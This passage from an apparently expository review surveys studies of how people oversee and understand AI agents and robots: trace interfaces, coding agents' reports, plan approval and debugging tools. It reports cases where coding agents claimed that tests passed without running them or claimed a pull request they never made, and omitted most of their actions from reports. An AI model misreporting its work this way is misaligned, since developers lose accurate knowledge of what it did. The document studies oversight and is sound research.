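The third study tested an interface that combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it took the user to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use a web browser freely and had about five minutes per answer.

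| | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| Wrong answers approved | 11 of 24 (46%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Right verdicts overall | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The paper does not report the counts in the first two rows, but its percentages and averages imply them. By these counts, people caught no more errors with the new interface than with the standard trace. Accuracy rose slightly only because they accepted two correct answers that people had rejected with the standard trace.

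Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. They count 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The effect on accuracy was 0.18. People caught errors faster with the new interface (*g* = −0.65), but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so there may have been no real gain in speed. The rise in confidence when people missed an error was larger (*g* = 0.85), with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88 that only just excludes zero. That calculation treats verdicts by the same person as independent, which probably makes the interval too narrow.

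The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence, since some marked requirements that the agent had not really met. One participant said a tick made the system seem "100% confident". Many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which may be why accuracy barely changed. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life, so both displays might perform worse there.

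*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people who oversaw coding agents, also found that confidence was a poor guide to how many defects people caught. Participants were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more of the defects in some tasks than in others. They ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

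### What coding agents leave out of their reports

Many users of coding agents read only the agent's final message. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how much of the agent's work these messages cover. They used a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects.

They compared three records from each session: the agent's plan, its final report, and a log of its tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command. The agent writes the plan and the report, while the surrounding software logs each tool call as the agent makes it. This log is more reliable than Magentic-UI's action text because no language model composes it.

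Omission is the share of logged actions that the report does not mention. If *L* is the log, and the researchers can match *m* of its actions to claims in the report, then:

Omission = 1 − m ÷ |L|

The bars mean "the number of items in". Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan, *P*:

Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) ÷ |P|

LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of steps that appears in both records in the same order, even if other steps come between them. Divergence is 0 if the agent took every planned step in order and 1 if it took none of them. Before calculating divergence, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted the steps into six types, including reading, writing (which covers editing) and executing (which covers running tests).

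Imagine that a developer asks an agent to fix the dates in a booking form. The agent plans to read the code, correct the date function and run the tests, which gives the sequence *read, write, execute*. The log contains eight actions:

1. **Read** the code for the form
2. **Execute** the tests, which fail
3. **Read** the date function
4. **Read** the settings
5. **Write** a correction to the date function
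6. **Read** the code for the calendar
7. **Write** a change to the calendar
8. **Write** a change to the settings

The agent then reports, "I corrected the date function and ran the tests." These two claims match actions 5 and 2, so omission is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The longest sequence that the plan and log share has two steps, such as *read, write*, because the agent ran no tests after it began editing. Divergence is therefore 1 − 2/3 = 0.33.

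Both claims in this report are true, but most readers would assume that the tests came after the correction and that they passed. The developer would also not learn that the agent had changed the settings.

In the real sessions, average omission was 0.906, which means that the researchers matched about one action in eleven to a claim in the agent's report. They matched each claim to at most one action, so if an agent edited 12 files and reported all 12 edits in one sentence, 11 of them could still count as omitted. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. With those numbers, omission could not fall below 1 − 4/59, or 0.93. The average therefore mostly reflects how short the reports are.

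Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a language model use only the report to reconstruct the types of action in the log. It scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and invented actions. A developer might do better, because the researchers told the model not to add actions that a competent agent would probably have taken. Most developers would guess, for example, that an agent had read a file before editing it.

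A short report can be informative if it includes the actions that best indicate the agent's goal. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, had 10 people guess what a simulated warehouse robot was trying to do as it revealed its plan one action at a time. The robot's goal was to collect two objects and leave by a particular door. In one condition, it began with the actions that best distinguished its real goal from the alternatives, such as "I will grab a red circle". After 20% of the plan, or about two actions, people chose the right goal 85% of the time. When the robot described its actions in the order it would take them, people needed almost the whole plan to do as well, because the first actions were uninformative moves along corridors.

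By the same logic, the developer in the booking example needs to know about the unexpected settings change much more than about the files the agent read, but the omission rate counts both equally. The rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a sparse report is a weak warning sign of such changes.

### Reports that drift towards the plan

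Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found an average divergence of 0.357 in the 2,646 sessions with both an identifiable plan and a log. Departing from the plan did not predict whether the developer would later have to correct the code, so it was not a sign of poor work. Agents may often learn things while working that make the original plan unsuitable.

The researchers then tested whether agents' reports resembled their plans more than their actions. They call this narrative repair, and calculate it from the report *R* as follows:

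Repair = LCS(R, P) ÷ |R| − LCS(R, L) ÷ |R|

In the booking example, the report's sequence is *write, execute*. The plan matches both steps in order, but the log matches only one, so repair is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair score was exactly zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. They moved closer to the plan as the agent departed further from it, and the repair score rose by about 0.08 for every 0.1 increase in divergence. When agents followed their plans exactly, the reports tended to be closer to the log.

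Part of this relationship may come from the formulas themselves, because a log that lacks variety raises both scores. Suppose an agent only reads files. Any plan that includes editing will match the log badly, which increases divergence. Any report that mentions editing will also match it badly, which increases repair, even if the agent did not base the report on the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich show that the lengths of the three records do not explain the result, but this does not rule out an effect of variety. They could test for this effect by comparing each report with a plan from an unrelated session. If repair still rose just as steeply with divergence, the reports would not be drifting towards the agents' own plans.

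### Why the study cannot say how often reports are false

False claims in an agent's report are more worrying than omissions, and users do complain about them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies failures described on Reddit, has a category for agents that misrepresent their actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure how common this is by checking whether the log supported each claim. Simple rules settled 45% of the claims, and a language model judged most of the rest. Overall, 35.3% were judged unsupported.

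To validate the model's judgments, they checked 99 of these claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. The model had found support for 66 of them, but the hand check found support for only 36. The two agreed on 55 claims, or 56%. Given how often each answered "supported", they would have agreed on about 45% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (0.556 − 0.455) ÷ (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

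A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers considered 0.185 far too low and drew no conclusions from the 35.3% figure. The hand-checked claims cannot replace that figure because the researchers chose them to cover each kind of verdict the model gave, not to be a representative sample.

An unsupported claim can still be true. In one session, the agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched through the test files and never run them. The tests might have passed if someone had run them, but the user had no evidence that they would. In another session, the agent reported creating a pull request, a formal proposal to merge code, but the log showed only that it had inspected existing work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that interfaces should flag claims about results when the log contains no action that could have verified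 them. Such a flag would probably help more than a longer report, because a developer could respond by running the tests.

### Approving a plan before the agent acts

Users can also try to prevent errors instead of looking for them afterwards. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that some developers set limits for an agent or plan the work with it before it starts. This helps only if people can recognise a bad plan.

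He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested this with 248 people and a simulated assistant that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model that is now very old. The assistant wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out. Three of the plans were flawed. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plans, correct the assistant's actions as it worked, do both, or do neither. They all said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The results below are for the 63 people who could do neither:

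| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Assistant succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Good | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Good | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of these people trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the good ones. Their trust therefore gave almost no indication of which plans were better, as with Viewer A, who approved every run in the earlier example.

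The currency plan shows that a plan can be easy to read and still mislead. The user wanted to buy euros and also sell dollars. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one. A tutorial had explained this rule to participants, but the plan's wording would not have reminded them of it. To predict the failure, they needed a structural mental model of how the software turned text into actions.

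He and colleagues count trust as calibrated if people trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. This scoring is questionable because they asked participants about the outcome. Participants who trusted the credit card plan were marked wrong, although the assistant usually succeeded at that task. Trusting the Japan plan was marked right, although the assistant nearly always failed. The Japan plan was fine, but the assistant then tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request, which participants could not have foreseen by reviewing the plan.

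Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust better calibrated. Editing raised success on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but it made good plans slightly worse on average. Success with the alarms fell from around 90% to below 80%. Letting people correct actions as they happened was more useful for the trip to Japan, where success rose from about 5% to 22%. The assistant was still wrong most of the time, but at that stage people had an itinerary to compare with their request. Taking part in either stage also made the work more demanding.

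### Seeing a robot's plan and stepping through it

A plan for a physical robot may be easier to judge if people can watch a simulation of it first. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a two-armed robot that performed kitchen tasks such as setting a table. A language model turned each typed request into a series of robot actions. Thirty-five people tried three versions of the interface, all of which could simulate the robot's movements. One version hid the plan, and another listed only its main steps. The full version also showed the smaller movements within each step, which people could edit and play one at a time.

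People rated the full version as more transparent than the one with no plan (4.77 against 4.34, p = 0.026). The version that listed only the main steps did not differ significantly from the one with no plan. Schroder and colleagues conclude that people need both to see the plan and to interact with it. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the full version did not differ significantly from the one that listed the main steps either. The full version also combined several features, so the study cannot show whether the extra detail, the playback or the editing mattered.

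These ratings measure how transparent the robot seemed, and nobody tested whether people could predict what it would do. People found the full version more demanding than the list of main steps, and were no more successful at the tasks with it. Some used the plan to discover that the system had misinterpreted their request. But six people were puzzled that similar requests led to different plans. The display showed them what the robot would do, but not that the language model's output varies between runs.

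### Reviewing a spreadsheet step by step

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel that pauses whenever it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause it explains the change and shows the formula and the cells involved. The user can ask about the step, correct it, or try an alternative without losing the original. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, completed one financial task with PISTA and another with an ordinary version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

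| | Ordinary agent | PISTA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of subtasks completed correctly | 50% | 53% |
| Problems detected per session | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Relevant points in people's explanations of what the agent did | 2.94 | 4.38 |

With PISTA, people's explanations included more of the agent's steps, formulas and reasons, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015). This is better evidence of understanding than a self-rating, but the researchers counted these points without scoring their accuracy. PISTA had also just shown people the formulas and described them in words, so they may have been repeating what they had read, as viewers of R5 could do with the names of its drives. The researchers could have asked people to predict how changing a particular cell would affect the spreadsheet, which would have required them to understand the formulas.

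People also said they understood PISTA better, had more control over it and trusted it more. Sabouri and colleagues describe this as calibrated trust that builds as users take part in the work. However, the finished spreadsheets were hardly more accurate than those from the ordinary agent, so the results did not justify much extra trust. One participant said they felt less need to check PISTA's work thoroughly because they trusted it more.

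## How developers and lay users differ in what they see and miss

Many of the people who overlooked errors in Magentic-UI's traces worked for a technology firm and already knew about agents, but they were doing a user's job of judging the agent's answers. A developer has to find out why an answer went wrong and change the system to prevent the same error. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) divides that work into capturing and organising the agent's traces, finding the component or step that caused the failure, and turning the diagnosis into a fix. A lay user needs to know what to expect from the agent and when to step in.

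If an agent guesses the price of an aquarium ticket, its user mainly needs to know that the price is a guess. The developer needs to know whether the agent guessed because a page failed to load, because its instructions discouraged it from asking, or for some other reason. A warning beside the price would be enough for the user but would hardly help the developer, who would learn more from a full log that few users would read. ABOD3 dealt with this problem by letting each viewer choose how much of a robot's plan to display.

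### A standard with different requirements for each audience

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, released the final version of IEEE 7001, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022), in March 2022. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain the draft, which they believe was the first standard on transparency. They define transparency as information that a system or its designers give someone, which must be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, and understandable to the recipient.

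The draft covers five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. In shortened form, the requirements for robots include these:

| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
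| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and the robot's outputs |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that also covers high-level decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log as well |

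Investigators need a record of what happened, and each of their levels adds to the one before. Users' levels do not have to build on each other, and several concern what the robot will do next. For example, Winfield and colleagues imagine someone asking a care robot what it would do if they fell down. The five audiences leave out developers because developers apply the standard, but someone debugging a robot needs much the same records as an investigator.

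Not every product needs the highest level. In one worked example, a fictional company designs a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals. It decides that users need a manual and an interactive guide but no answers to "why" or "what if" questions, because the robot has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. The company chooses a level 3 log for accident investigators.

An assessor checks whether the required feature is present but does not have to test whether anyone understands it. A manual is enough for level 1, even though Theodorou and Wortham, who co-wrote the draft, had objected that a manual could satisfy the fourth EPSRC principle. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can make people overconfident.

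In 2021, answering "why" and "what if" questions was beyond the state of the art in robotics. Language models can now produce fluent answers to both, so these levels are easy to imitate. They are harder to meet, because the answers must be honest and relevant to the causes of the behaviour. A plausible explanation that a second model writes afterwards, without access to the first model's process, would be hard to defend as honest or relevant in this sense.

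### Debugging an agent by rewinding it

Developers can test an explanation by changing something and running the agent again. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues built a tool for this, AGDebugger, in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025). They tried it on a team of five agents, including an Orchestrator and a Web Surfer with the same roles as in Magentic-UI.

One question asked how many times the New York Yankees baseball player with the most walks in 1977 batted that season, by the official count of "at bats". The agents exchanged 71 messages and gave the wrong answer. A developer could investigate as follows:

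1. **Inspect the messages.** The Web Surfer reached the right page but misread the table of statistics. The Orchestrator had told it to find the player with the most walks and report his at bats, without mentioning that it should sort the table first.
2. **Return to an earlier point.** AGDebugger saves the state of every agent before each message, including the Web Surfer's page and scroll position. The developer can therefore go back to the moment before the Web Surfer received the instruction.
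3. **Edit the message.** The developer tells the Web Surfer to sort the table by walks, from highest to lowest, and report the at bats in the first row.
4. **Rerun the agents.** They continue from the edited message, and the tool displays the new run beside the old one.

If the agents now give the correct answer, 519, the vague instruction was probably at fault. Reading the trace could suggest this explanation but not test it. However, AGDebugger restores the agents' environment only approximately, and it cannot take back an email they have already sent.

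In the first part of the user study, six people with backgrounds in computer science looked for errors in two failed runs. They used AGDebugger for one run and a simpler version, which could not rewind the agents, for the other. They described the errors equally well with both tools, though five of the six preferred AGDebugger. They read for about 10 of their 15 minutes with AGDebugger before trying an edit.

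In the second part, eight other people received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to a correct answer. Only two succeeded. Participants still rated the rewinding feature 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, and several said that editing messages had improved their understanding of the agents. Epperson and colleagues did not test that understanding separately.

All eight participants had experience with language models, but some gave the Web Surfer reasonable instructions that it couldn't follow, such as to visit three websites before replying, because it could do only one thing per instruction. People who approved the flawed currency plan in He and colleagues' experiment made a similar mistake. In both cases, people needed to know the limits of a particular system, which general knowledge of AI does not supply.

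Participants also struggled to tell whether an edit had worked, since agents can behave differently each time they run. If a team of agents would succeed in one rerun out of ten without any edits, someone who made five useless edits and reran the agents once after each would have a 41% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁵), and might credit the last edit. The agents in the study consistently failed the chosen questions, so lucky successes were probably rarer than in this example. Even so, rerunning the agents several times with the same edit would give developers better evidence that it worked.

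### Newer tools for reading traces

Hutter and Pradel (2026) tested AgentStepper, a similar tool for coding agents, with 12 computer science students and doctoral candidates. The tool shows a run as two parallel chats, one between the agent's program and the language model and one between the program and its tools. It summarises each message in a sentence and lists every change to the code. Half the participants used it, and the others read the agents' logs in an ordinary code editor. Everyone answered 14 questions about one trace and then looked for a bug in each of two other agents.

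| | Logs | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Median score on questions about the trace | 64% | 67% |
| Successful attempts to identify a bug | 2 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Reported frustration (out of 7) | 5.4 | 2.4 |

One of the bugs stopped an agent from changing any code, although its editing tool reported success. AgentStepper's list of changes exposed the contradiction, which was hard to spot in the logs. A tool may therefore help most when it shows an agent's messages alongside independent evidence of what happened.

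Hutter and Pradel report a statistically significant advantage for AgentStepper on both bugs, but the counts do not support this. For each bug, three of five people with the tool succeeded, compared with one of six without it (exact test, p ≈ 0.24). Combining the two bugs gives p ≈ 0.07, even if each person's two attempts are treated as independent. The tool made little difference on the questions about the trace, and people more familiar with language-model agents generally scored higher in both groups.

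*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) compared developers with lay users ("XAI" means explainable AI). Ten software developers and ten people in jobs such as design and product management tried to work out why a coding agent had failed. They saw one failure as a raw trace, another with an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and a third as a structured report with a diagram, a stated cause and recommended fixes.

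| | Raw trace | Chatbot's explanation | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' accuracy about the cause | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Non-technical people's accuracy about the cause | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Developers' confidence (1–7) | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Non-technical people's confidence (1–7) | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

Non-technical people who had the report did much better than developers who had only the trace. But the cause was stated in the report, so they could have repeated it without understanding the failure. The system that wrote the reports also miscategorized 6 of 32 failures. A developer who doubted a report could check the trace, but most non-technical readers would have to trust the report. The study is weak evidence because it was small and its failure counts are inconsistent. One table lists one planning failure among the 32, while the discussion puts planning failures at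 43.8%.

Developers can also compare many runs, while a lay user normally sees only their own. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes a tool that searches collections of traces for patterns. In the paper's example, an agent used Python code in 112 runs that ended in a wrong answer. In 94 of them, the code ran without errors but used the wrong mathematical model. In the 19 runs where the agent cross-checked its work, it never caught the mistake. A user who saw one of these runs would have little reason to doubt the answer, because the code ran and the agent appeared to have checked it.

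### What software practitioners say they understand

Most people who use coding agents at work did not build them. They know far more about software than lay users but may know little about how their agent chooses its actions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 such practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115.

In the survey, 73.0% of practitioners said they fully understood their agent's behaviour, 24.3% said they partly did, 0.9% said they did not, and the rest were unsure. Nobody checked these answers, so they measure confidence rather than the accuracy of practitioners' mental models.

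Almost half the interviewees said they understood only partly or not at all, which gives reason to doubt the survey results. One said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". Another knew some of the principles of machine learning but not what the coding tool was doing "under the hood". A third interviewee could not tell what the background helper agents were doing or what instructions they had. The interview and survey results may differ partly because interviewees talked freely while survey respondents picked from a list.

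The survey answers suggest that "full understanding" had a limited meaning for many people. Of the 115 respondents, 62.6% doubted that agents were really taking the actions they claimed, so at least 41 people must have reported full understanding despite having these doubts. They may have meant that they understood the agent's output, or how such agents generally work.

Practitioners mostly learn what an agent has done by checking its work. In the survey, 73.9% reviewed its changes by hand, 67.0% checked its reasoning text, logs or action trace, and 39.1% used another tool or agent. One interviewee stepped in whenever an agent claimed to have done something without showing the changes. Practitioners can catch a bad edit this way, but they learn less about why the agent made it or what it will do next. Of the 107 people who answered later questions, 42.1% said they sometimes skipped or cut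 short their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

### Data scientists who misread their own tools

Earlier research on simpler systems did compare experts' confidence with their performance. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied data scientists, who build and check prediction models. The models in the study used details such as age, education and occupation to predict whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year. They took no actions, so they were not agents.

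Participants used one of two popular interpretability tools. One draws charts of a generalised additive model, which calculates a separate score for each input and adds the scores up. The other, SHAP, divides the credit for a more complex model's prediction among its inputs.

The researchers gave 11 data scientists a model, its data and one of the tools, and asked them questions designed to reveal six common problems. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, to mimic a careless way of filling in missing values. This produced a spike at 38 in the chart of age against income. Only four people questioned the spike. One person wrote that the chart "clearly shows" the effect of being 38 and concluded that it "makes sense".

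On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing one. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available and widely used.

A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience found similar gaps. For each of three types of chart, fewer than 6% could accurately describe what the score on its axis meant, and about half did not understand it at all. The researchers also showed some people charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important details looked the most important. These people had less confidence in the model but rated it about as ready for use as people who saw the correct charts did.

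Experience helped in some ways. People who had used machine learning for longer read values off the charts more accurately, were less willing to deploy the model, and were slightly less confident that it was reasonable (a correlation of −0.27). People who felt sure they understood the charts also tended to read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49). But someone can read a value correctly without knowing what it represents or whether the data behind it are sound.

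The 2020 research could not show whether the tools had made people's understanding worse, because every participant had one. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added a group without a tool, in an experiment whose analysis they had registered in advance. All 119 participants had experience with machine learning. Those with static charts spent about a fifth as long on the task as those with no tool, and their answers about the data and model were 17% less accurate.

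The researchers think the charts encouraged people to settle for the first plausible answer. In their example, a model predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Asked how to change the prediction for a 37-year-old passenger from survival to death, someone might suggest raising the age to 70, because older passengers were less likely to survive. But that would not change the prediction for this passenger, who was travelling first class.

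People found interactive tools, which let them explore the data and test changes, harder to use and still gave inaccurate answers. In exploratory analyses, neither experience with machine learning nor a better mental model of the tool prevented these shortcuts. People who answered accurately tended to be more sceptical and less confident. This does not prove that scepticism caused the accuracy, since noticing a problem may have made people sceptical.

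### The same explanations with and without AI training

*Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) suggested giving the same explanation to engineers and to lay passengers of self-driving cars to see how their backgrounds affected their responses. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) similarly compared people with and without a background in AI and found that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers.

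Hecate He (2021), who summarised an earlier version of the paper for the technology news site Synced, lists two further findings. Both groups found uses for the explanations that the designers had not intended. Both also liked human-like explanations but had different ideas of what made an explanation human-like. A designer who tests an explanation only on colleagues may therefore misjudge how lay users will interpret it.

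The same faith in numbers could lead people to trust percentages too readily in displays such as TalkTuner's. Experts may be better able to find out how the designers calculated a percentage, but may not bother to. Participants' ratings in Ehsan and colleagues' study measured how they perceived the explanations, so the ratings don't show which group would have predicted the AI's behaviour better.

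### How far expertise protects

Technical knowledge seems to help most when the evidence is raw. Developers in Joshi's study found the cause of a failure in a raw trace more often than non-technical people did, and experienced data scientists were better at reading charts. Knowing a specific agent's limits is probably even more useful, as the failed edits in AGDebugger suggest.

Expertise protects people much less against a polished display that supports a plausible story. Experience with machine learning did not stop people from taking shortcuts with interpretability tools. A technical background did not help people in Levy and colleagues' deletion test, and some viewers with technical backgrounds still invented goals for R5. These studies used very different tasks, and few compared experts with lay users, but they suggest that designers should not assume an explanation is safe for lay users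 just because experts find it convincing.

Developers' main advantage is that they can experiment by changing an instruction, rerunning the agent several times and comparing the results with what an explanation implies. Lay users can sometimes experiment too, as with TalkTuner's controls. If an agent sends emails or spends money, they would need a way to test it without real consequences.

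## Animal or human form and voice in robots and screen characters

A lay user who meets a robot for the first time usually has no trace to read and no safe way to experiment, so they start from how it looks and sounds. Haring, Kim and Pittman argue in *Explainable Robot Design Based on a Robot Theory of Mind* that surface cues are among the first things people use to form a mental model of a robot. Some of these cues are reliable, such as a missing arm, which means the robot cannot pick up a cup, but others, such as a painted smile, have no connection with what the robot's program can do.

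### What people expect from a robot's body

Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2024), in *Singing the Body Electric*, measured how closely people's expectations follow a robot's form. They used a collection of 165 social robots, each of which about 30 people had rated from pictures on scales from −3 to 3. They then trained a statistical model to predict a robot's average ratings from three kinds of information: 59 coded features, such as its height and whether it had a mouth; the pictures themselves; and the metaphors people chose for it, such as "a dog" or "a kiosk". They tested the model on robots it had not seen and compared its error with that of always guessing the average:

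Share predicted = 1 − (model's error ÷ error of guessing the average)

The published errors give these results for the model that used all three kinds of information:

| Expectation | Typical spread between robots (points) | Share predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction through touch | 1.19 | 75% |
| Nonverbal communication | 0.67 | 62% |
| Warmth | 0.46 | 35% |
| Perception and interpretation | 0.53 | 35% |
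| Competence | 0.42 | 30% |
| Discomfort | 0.63 | 23% |

A robot's form therefore predicts well whether people will expect it to interact through touch, but is much worse at predicting how competent they will think it is. People gave most of the robots fairly similar competence ratings, which left little variation for the model to predict. Some of the remaining error is also noise, because each robot had only about 30 raters.

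These figures describe people's expectations, which nobody compared with what the robots could do. Decorative hands might raise expectations of touch as much as working hands do. People can also infer one ability from another. Dennler and colleagues cite earlier work by Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa in which people expected robots that used speech to be better at handling objects, though the two abilities are technically unrelated. People can keep such mistaken beliefs even after interacting with a robot.

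Haring and colleagues built a website, Build-A-Bot, where visitors get a card naming an ability, such as acting autonomously or experiencing joy, and design a robot with that ability from a set of parts. The site records each change and the order in which people choose parts. If most people start with the same part for one ability but not for others, that part probably signals the ability to them. Designers could then use it on robots that have the ability and avoid it on those that do not.

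### A robot that speaks its plan

Researchers at Bath used R5, a small tracked robot with no face and originally no voice, to test the ABOD3 display. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) had a robot of this kind speak about its plan as it ran, as an alternative to a display where a screen would be impractical or impossible.

A robot can generate speech from the same planner messages that drive the display. Where ABOD3 would highlight the "Emergency Avoid" box, a talking robot uses a speech synthesiser to say a phrase such as "starting Emergency Avoid".

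Speech is far slower than the robot's planner. If a phrase takes a second and a half, a planner that runs eight cycles a second will complete 12 cycles before the robot finishes talking. The robot therefore has to skip most events, for example by announcing only changes of drive, and the rule for choosing which events to announce limits what a listener can learn.

A display also shows all the robot's drives at once, including inactive ones, and its glow lasts long enough for a viewer who looks away to catch up. Spoken phrases are brief and come one at a time, so speech is probably worse for learning how the robot ranks its goals. However, people can keep watching the robot while they listen.

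In these initial experiments, speech was associated with a significant improvement in understanding, similar to the display's. It had no significant effect on people's emotional response, though it may have slightly increased positive feelings about the robot.

Speech had a larger effect on confidence. In Wortham's thesis, people who watched a talking robot on video were much more likely to say they understood its behaviour. In the earlier online experiment, the display had barely changed the share of people who said this. Some extra confidence is reasonable when people have learned something, but the participants' mental models remained inaccurate even with speech.

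Wortham suggests that "we might be more easily deceived by talking robots than silent ones". The results fit this suggestion but do not test it, because the robot's statements came from its real plan. A direct test would have the robot sometimes announce the wrong drive and measure whether people believed a voice more readily than a caption.

### Separating the words from the voice

Adding speech to a silent robot changes two things. People receive information about the plan, and they also hear a machine talk, which might make it seem more capable whatever the words are. A comparison between a talking robot and a silent one cannot separate these effects. Three other comparisons could:

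| One group | Other group | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Hears R5 announce its current drive | Hears R5 speak phrases recorded during a different run | Whether the words match the behaviour |
| Hears the phrases | Reads the same phrases as captions at the same moments | Hearing instead of reading |
| Hears the voice from R5 | Hears the same voice from a loudspeaker across the room | Whether the robot itself seems to be talking |

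The comparison with a different run would also help with the label problem in the display experiments. Both groups would hear "Detect Human" and could copy it into their answers, so any difference in accuracy would have to come from hearing it at the right time. If both groups were equally confident but only one was accurate, the voice would be making people confident even when its words did not help them answer accurately.

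*Bridging the Awareness Gap* (Zhao, Duggi and Yuan, 2026) uses separate robots for acting and talking. Stretch 3, a mobile robot with an arm, fetches objects out of the user's sight, while the humanoid robot Pepper stays with the user and reports what Stretch 3 is doing. Pepper's reports give users information they could not get by watching. The arrangement also raises a new question for measurement, because users could credit Pepper with knowledge or control that belongs to Stretch 3.

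The timing and length of an explanation matter too. In *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction*, Nair, Rossi and Rossi recruited 85 people for a study of a robot that folded and moved clothes, sometimes making errors or behaving unexpectedly. They used a video-sequencing task designed to assess how legible and predictable a robot's behaviour is. Short explanations in real time got the highest transparency score, followed by detailed explanations when the robot changed its plan. A robot with time for only a few phrases might do best to use the longer ones for changes of plan.

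*Unveiling the Learning Curve* compared three ways for a robot to show 108 people how its learning was going: talking to itself aloud ("inner speech"), using emotional expressions, or doing both. People perceived the robot as warmer when it did both, but someone can find a robot warm without knowing what it has learned.

### A bee-like cover

Wortham also gave the robot a simple bee-like cover and compared it with a very similar robot that looked like a machine. The two behaved almost identically, but people rated the bee-like robot as more intelligent and more likeable, and gave more accurate descriptions of what it was doing.

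The higher intelligence ratings cannot reflect a real difference, because a cover does not change how the planner chooses actions. The gain in accuracy is more surprising, but Wortham suggests that an animal form may attract closer visual attention. People who look more closely at a robot are more likely to notice that it slows near obstacles or flashes its lights at a person.

The metaphor might also have helped, because R5 roams in search of something, as a bee does. If so, a cover resembling a delivery van might have lowered accuracy by suggesting that the robot was carrying a load. If attention is the reason, any eye-catching cover should help. A plain box would be another useful comparison, because a cover can also hide wires and circuit boards that remind people they are looking at a machine.

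The cover had a cost. It drew attention away from the transparency measures and reduced how much they could add to accuracy. Whether a designer should then avoid covers depends on the actual scores, as an invented example shows:

| | Without display | With display | Benefit of display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare robot | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
| Covered robot, case A | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| Covered robot, case B | 40% | 58% | 18 points |

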